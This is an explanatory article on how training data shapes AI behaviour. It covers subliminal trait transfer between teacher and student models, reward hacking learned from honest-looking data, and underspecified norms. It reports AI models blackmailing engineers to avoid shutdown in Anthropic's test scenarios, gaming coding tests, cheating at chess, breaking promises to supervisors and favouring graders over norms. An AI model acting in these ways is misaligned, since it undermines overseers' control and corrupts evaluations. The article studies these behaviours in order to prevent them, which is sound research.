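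Changing the student was a better test, because any capable model should be able to learn from a general hint about owls if the lists contained one. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. The effect also failed to transfer between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the team thinks were trained from the same earlier version. The lists therefore seem to contain patterns that affect a student only if it shares an origin with the teacher.

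### Why a common starting point matters

A language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so changing a teacher model's parameters to make it express a preference for owls also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers. If a student model started as the same model as the teacher, training it on those numbers tends to move its parameters in the direction the teacher's moved.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b. Its score for "owl" is a + b, and its score for the number 285 is 2a − b. Making the teacher love owls raises both parameters by 1, which raises its owl score by 2 and, as a side effect, its score for 285 by 1.

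The student learns only that the teacher favours 285. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score for 285, so a small step might add 0.2 to a and subtract 0.1 from b. This raises the student's score for 285 by 0.5 and its owl score by 0.1. If the student were a different model, whose score for 285 was b − 2a, learning to favour 285 would subtract 0.2 from a and add 0.1 to b, and its owl score would fall by 0.1.

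Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. The argument is short if training minimises squared differences between the student's outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of effects that each parameter has on the outputs used in training. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a training step of size η changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

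Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. This guarantee does not hold if the two models started out different, because the student then has a different J. The theorem covers only one small step, so it does not predict which traits a student will acquire over a whole training run.

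The effect also appears outside language. The team trained a small image classifier on images that contained no digits, and had it copy only the teacher outputs that did not stand for any digit. The classifier still learned to recognise handwritten digits.

### What later work has found

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that fine-tuning a student on numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar shift. Cancelling the shift in the student removed over half of the acquired behaviour, and cancelling it in the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the effect. For some animals, such as raccoons, pushing the original model in the corresponding direction did not make it name the animal, and students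 did not acquire those preferences.

The patterns in the data can be simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Small Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. For the Pythia models, much of the signal was therefore a slight overuse of some numbers, which nobody could see in a single list. A statistical comparison with another model's lists might reveal the overuse, but not that it had anything to do with an animal.

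Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a common starting point. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and their probability of naming it typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students showed this stronger preference, with a typical rise of only 0.8 points.

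Researchers have disagreed more about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They found no effect when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one of their settings, a student model gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

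Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that subliminal learning does not require LoRA. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference. A developer could therefore find no problem when testing a dataset with one training setup, then get one by using more of the same data. Nief and colleagues' result about prompts suggests that the test should also include the system prompt used in training.

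Cloud and colleagues studied mostly simple preferences. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher that cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none without one, although their training data contained neither names nor French.

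In both experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. In the French experiment, training on the written numbers alone took 50 times as many lists and produced a weaker effect. The researchers do not claim to have shown that such transfer matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

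Some results that look subliminal have a more ordinary explanation. Feng and colleagues describe a related method in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions and a filter removes any answer that hints at the preference. The preference can still pass to unrelated models, but later investigations found that the answers contained faint traces of it that human readers and language models could often identify.

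### Honest answers that led to cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In programming, a model may write code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result without solving the problem. Developers usually assume that a model learns this because training rewarded it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce the habit without rewarding a single hack:

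1. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A test might expect the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20, so only code that made an exception for it could pass every test.
2. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions. It did so 28% of the time.
3. They generated ten solutions to each problem and kept an honest one if there was any. A language model judged the solutions, and the team checked for hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
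4. They fine-tuned the same model on the reasoning and the honest code, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. A second model, trained on the same examples with the instruction left in, cheated less often. Both models learned from the same honest code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference.

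According to the team, the instruction had made the model think about the tests. In the problem about the smallest of three numbers, for example, the model noticed the wrong test, considered adding a condition to satisfy it, and then wrote correct code. The labels were right about the code but did not cover this reasoning. Keeping the instruction during training accounts for such thoughts. Without it, the model learns to think about satisfying the tests when nobody has asked it to, which may lead to a hack on a new problem.

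### How suspicious the reasoning looked

The post quoted several passages in which the model openly considered cheating. One reader replied that the result was only slightly surprising if all the reasoning looked like this, and asked for random examples. Azarbal then sampled ten, of which seven looked innocent, two suspicious and one borderline. A language model that checked the whole dataset found that 50% of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong.

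These figures partly support the reader, since most of the reasoning was ordinary and somebody who read only a few examples could easily have approved the data. But about a third of the examples showed an intention to pass the tests, and an annotator asked to look for it would have found it.

Nobody in the discussion had directly tested how much the reasoning contributed. Another reader predicted that removing the examples that stated an intention to pass the tests would greatly weaken the effect. Others proposed training on the code without any reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed this would be valuable.

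Because GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student, the team checked whether subliminal learning could be the whole explanation by training other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the team deleted the instruction than when they left it in. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

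The experiment covers one small coding task, and its authors think this mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat. But similar gaps in labelling appear elsewhere. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) removed every hacked answer during reinforcement learning. Four of ten runs still ended in hacking, because correct answers that also attempted the hack had stayed in the data.

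Filtering works much better when the label covers the text that contains the fault. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing every example of hacking before supervised fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Recording which model wrote the data

Annotators could have caught the reasoning about tests if they'd had a better guideline, but no guideline would help them detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers. To deal with faults that no reader can see, a developer needs information that is not in the text, starting with which model wrote it.

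A provenance record for model-written data should name the exact version of the model that wrote it, the model that version was trained from, and the system prompt used during writing. The prompt matters because deleting it turned honest solutions into training data for cheating. If the model that wrote the data later turns out to have a fault, the developer can use the record to find and remove everything it wrote, including the parts that look harmless. OpenAI could search its reused answers for goblins, but a list of numbers that passes on a tendency to cheat at chess contains no word to search for.

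The record also shows whether writer and student share a starting point. Using a writer from an unrelated family of models makes subliminal learning much less likely, though the student can still pick up any habit visible in the text. The record should also include models that only score answers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a student can acquire a judge model's trait through the judge's scores, but they did not detect the effect when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model.

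Records help only once somebody knows that the model that wrote the data has a fault, so developers should also test a model before using its output as training data. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them, and they recommend safety evaluations that examine more than behaviour. Some tools for this now exist. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from how fine-tuning changed a student's parameters. It also cites a method that recovers a teacher's trait from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

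### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

When training examples include reasoning, the reasoning needs its own label. *PRIME* (2026), a test of automatic checkers for mathematics and engineering, shows that a checker that looks only at the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed derivation. For the programming data, an annotator could have separately labelled whether the code was honest and whether the reasoning was directed at solving the problem or at satisfying the tests.

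Removing every mention of cheating would probably go too far. Tice and colleagues improved their models with documents in which an AI considers a bad action, rejects it and explains why. In the programming examples, the model often considered an exception and then wrote the correct code. A label should therefore record whether the reasoning rejects cheating and why.

Training on reasoning can also teach habits that are not misconduct. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared student models trained on reasoning written by two other models. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two, more often proposed a second approach before working through the first. Its students copied this pattern and did worse on new problems. Labelling examples for correctness would not reveal the difference, but recording which model wrote each example would let a developer compare the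 two sources.

Even when the reasoning in training data has been checked, developers still need a record of which model wrote it. In Cloud and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the answers were correct and the reasoning had passed a check for misalignment, but the student model became misaligned anyway. The only warning before training was that a misaligned model had written the data.

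## From correct examples to a norm that holds in new situations

Suppose a developer has removed every fault described so far. In each of 10,000 fine-tuning conversations, a user makes a factual error and the assistant politely corrects it. The reasoning is honest, and a well-behaved model wrote the answers. The trained model may still fail to correct users in other situations, because the conversations fit more than one rule, a problem researchers call underspecification.

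### Several rules that fit the same examples

The table compares three rules the model could learn from these conversations. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers in training, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests.

| Situation | "Correct the user" | "Correct the user on facts" | "Say what the grader wants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says Sydney is the capital of Australia | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects |
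| The user's business plan rests on bad reasoning | Corrects | Says nothing | Depends on the grader |
| The user gets a fact wrong, and the model believes the grader rewards agreement | Corrects | Corrects | Agrees |

The training data contains only situations like the one about Sydney, where all three rules lead to the same answer. A test with the business plan would show whether the model corrects only facts. To learn whether it follows the grader, a tester needs a case where the grader and the norm conflict.

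*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. Training in such an environment may produce a model that is just as capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the simple example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

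More examples of the same kind do not help. If training worked like ideal statistical inference, the odds that the model had learned rule A and not rule B would be

odds after training = odds before training × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)

When both rules predict every example equally well, the fraction is 1, so even 10,000 examples do not change the odds. Real training resembles this only loosely, but the formula helps explain why a few conflicting examples were enough to turn the model that chose ships' crews away from its charter. All the other examples fitted both the charter and the lowest price, so they did not favour either rule.

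A developer can therefore add examples where the rules give different answers, or intervene before fine-tuning to try to change which rule the model is likely to learn. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly argues that the solution a model learns in reinforcement learning can depend on which strategies it tries at the beginning.

A dataset can also be ambiguous about when a rule applies. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification constantly, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Similarly, a model might learn to contradict everybody if every user in its training data is wrong, so the data should include users who are right. The team now has a language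 model search batches of new examples for patterns that occur too often, because someone reading the examples one at a time would not notice them.

### The gap in Claude's safety training

Anthropic met a more serious case with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the model worked as an agent with access to tools such as email, and learned that the company planned to shut it down. It sometimes tried to prevent this by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

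1. The safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training on coding tasks.
3. The safety training had not covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools, so the data was consistent with both "behave ethically" and "behave ethically in a chat". The pretraining data also included many stories in which an AI facing shutdown behaves badly. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often, as if the safety training had shaped only one of the characters the model could play.

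Two further results support this explanation. Misbehaviour became less common during reinforcement learning, which should not have happened if that training was the cause. The model also improved somewhat faster on the test scenarios when the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chats used in reinforcement learning, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful.

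### Right conduct with and without reasons

The team first tried to close the gap with training scenarios that resembled the tests. In each, the assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A language model filtered the transcripts, keeping about 10,000 in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these correct examples reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

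Next, the researchers generated new answers with an added instruction in the system prompt, which told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The new answers contained more ethical reasoning. In one, an agent that could have improved its position by changing performance data wrote that this would be falsifying records, and decided to raise its objections through proper channels. Training on the best set of these answers cut the rate to about 3%.

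In the experiment with honest code, deleting an instruction to pass the tests taught a model to cheat. The same technique taught a model to behave better here because the remaining reasoning was about ethics.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the instruction also encouraged transparency and deference to people. But the amount of data does not explain the difference, since the results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private reasoning, so "reasons" here means the explanations in its visible answers.

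The most efficient dataset was less like the tests. In it, users face ethical dilemmas and the assistant advises them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up decisions while keeping people in charge of the important ones.

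| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right conduct only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More scenarios of that kind (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

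In the final step, a Claude model compared each conversation with the relevant section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public account of the values it wants the model to have, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without this step, the advice helped little, whereas leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the answers, and changing the subject of the examples was not enough.

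Doing well on the tests after training on the advice is better evidence that a model has learned a general norm than doing well after training on scenarios that resembled the tests. A model trained on those scenarios could do well by learning to recognise and avoid traps, but the advice contained no traps for the assistant. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

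### Teaching principles through documents

If reasons help, a developer can also teach the principles behind them directly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents that discussed the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AI characters who act well. They trained a model on these documents before teaching it to chat. With a large collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This result covers only the blackmail tests, and the model had little other safety training, so it isn't comparable with the 22% in the table.

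Many of the stories showed an AI keeping calm in a difficult conversation or setting a reasonable boundary, with narration explaining why it acted as it did. The stories were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents made misaligned behaviour 1.3 to 3 times less common than using the other documents alone. Like Tice and colleagues' stories about AI systems that choose well, these stories may change what a model expects an AI to do. The team does not know whether the focus on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

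Documents also taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives some reason for caution about such comparisons. Documents about compassion for animals worked better than question-and-answer pairs, but the model trained on documents had learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the model trained on pairs had learned from about 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

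The effect of Anthropic's documents lasted longer. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their advantage. But this reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described.

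Two other experiments used reinforcement learning that did not reward the norm. In OpenAI's test, documents about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference to how its models acted as agents. OpenAI used different documents, so the type of reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for this result. Baines and colleagues changed only the method of post-training, again using examples that fitted both the charter and the lowest price. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than one that had not. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Principles learned from documents therefore seem to need later training that supports them.

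### Model spec midtraining

Model spec midtraining first trains a model on documents that discuss a specification of its intended behaviour and the reasons for it, then on example conversations that show the behaviour. The documents are meant to teach the model which of several possible rules the examples illustrate.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues tested this with preferences about cheese. They wrote two specifications that both favoured cream cheese over Brie, but one explained this as a preference for affordable things and the other as a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability explanation then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political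 questions. Since the conversations were identical, this difference must have come from the documents.

The team then tried the method on agents. The specification explained, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The model was fine-tuned on short chats, but in the tests it handled a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by doing harm.

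| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. But given enough examples, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B with written reasoning did about as well without the documents.

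Li and colleagues also compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misaligned actions. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Explaining the reason for a rule can therefore help a model apply it as intended, even in cases the rule does not mention.

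Baines and colleagues later repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether documents and fine-tuning achieve more together than their separate effects would predict, so they calculated

combined effect = both − documents only − fine-tuning only + neither

Testing two values on six models gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. For Llama, combining the documents with the cheese conversations worked for American values but not for affordability. Some models had become more pro-American from the documents alone. The team ran each combination of value and model only once, but the results suggest that a developer cannot rely on documents to determine how a model interprets its examples.

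The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. A 110-billion-parameter model trained on documents about those two clauses followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

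### Learning the grader in place of the norm

A model that tries to please its grader can look exactly like one that follows the norm, as long as the grader rewards the norm. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them by changing what the model believes about its grader:

1. They wrote documents about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants, without describing how any model behaves.
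2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same test and compared what they did.

Each copy has to learn about both the grader and the developers. If the documents described only the grader, a model trying to help its developers might treat the grader's preference as theirs.

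In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a programming task. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

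Because rates near 0% or 100% cannot move much further, the team mostly compares log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the gap in the promise test grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Fourteen coding tests of smaller style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend on average. Successive versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gaps changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

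The team checked the method on models it had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, though it had trouble with a model trained to please users. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, learned to tamper with its tests during training, and the same training raised its average shift towards the grader on one question of style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader expected safety training to make a model side more with its developers, which is plausible. But safety training usually has a grader too, and Højmark and colleagues worry that this training may teach a model what the safety grader rewards without changing why the model behaves well.

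This makes it harder to apply Anthropic's finding that varied training helps. Varied training can teach a model to correct mistakes about business plans as well as capital cities, because a model that corrects only facts would then score badly. But it would not penalise a model that seeks high scores, since that strategy works in every task where the grader can detect a failure. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. To discourage reward-seeking, a developer would need tasks in which following the norm and seeking a high score lead to different actions, but in reinforcement learning the grader decides which action to reward.

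OpenAI has published more encouraging results from mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model improved on dozens of other tests, including some graded in ways not used in training. This is evidence against the idea that it had learned to satisfy one particular grader, though a model that works out what each new grader rewards could also do well.

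### Whether these models learned the norm

Kutasov and colleagues' results support only the claim that training on advice and documents improved conduct in situations quite unlike the training examples. It is less clear that the models learned the intended norm. The advice differed from the tests in form, but both concerned the same fault, because the team first gave the model that wrote the advice a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Anthropic has since studied other failures of AI agents in simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a code change, and good results on blackmail do not show how a model will behave in those cases.

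Anthropic wrote the constitution, produced the training data, chose the tests and judged its own models. Results from another company make it less likely that its findings were an accident of its methods. Google DeepMind used similar advice chats to train Gemini 3 Flash, which improved on all four of the team's safety tests. Training on documents helped on most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. In one test, another model pressed Gemini over five turns and adapted to its replies. Multi-turn tests matter for the norm of telling users when they are wrong, because a model that corrects a user in one reply may still give in when the user objects.

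Another possibility is that the models memorised the principles without adopting them. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models with better knowledge of the constitution also blackmailed less, but they had trained on more documents, which could explain both results. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. Google DeepMind's early models could name the desired traits before they reliably showed them, and some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

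A model might also treat the principles as a description of what its developers want to see. A reader raised this concern about Li and colleagues' work on model spec midtraining, and one of the team replied that the model is normally trained on the documents before it has learned that it is an assistant. The experiments on agents were an exception, because the team wanted to test models that had already had post-training.

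An independent check would need tests that separate the norm from each of these alternatives.

| What the model may have learned | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| How to act in scenarios like the tests | New situations, written by people who have not seen the training data |
| The words of the principles | Repeated pressure, or tasks in which following the norm is costly |
| What the grader wants | Copies of the model with opposite beliefs about the grader |
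| How to recognise a test | Situations taken from real use |

Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter favoured. Models fine-tuned without conflicting examples kept choosing that crew, while the model fine-tuned with 2% conflicting examples abandoned it more often as the price rose. To make the cases realistic, OpenAI has had models write the next reply in anonymised ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to produce deception. OpenAI also notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could make that problem worse by teaching a model what such tests look like.

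Outside researchers also need access to the models and the data. Li and colleagues released their trained models, so Baines and colleagues could measure them again and found misaligned actions in 3% and 11% of cases, close to the published 5% and 7%. But Baines and colleagues had to recreate some of the training data and code. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that contradicted the specification, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still gave partial protection, since the rate without them was 65%.

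Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its experiments in this way, because the company has not released the Claude models it trained for them. To test whether a model is learning to please its grader, researchers also need versions saved during training. Apollo Research could compare versions of o3 only because it worked with OpenAI. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outside assessments of training runs to become a standard part of AI safety.
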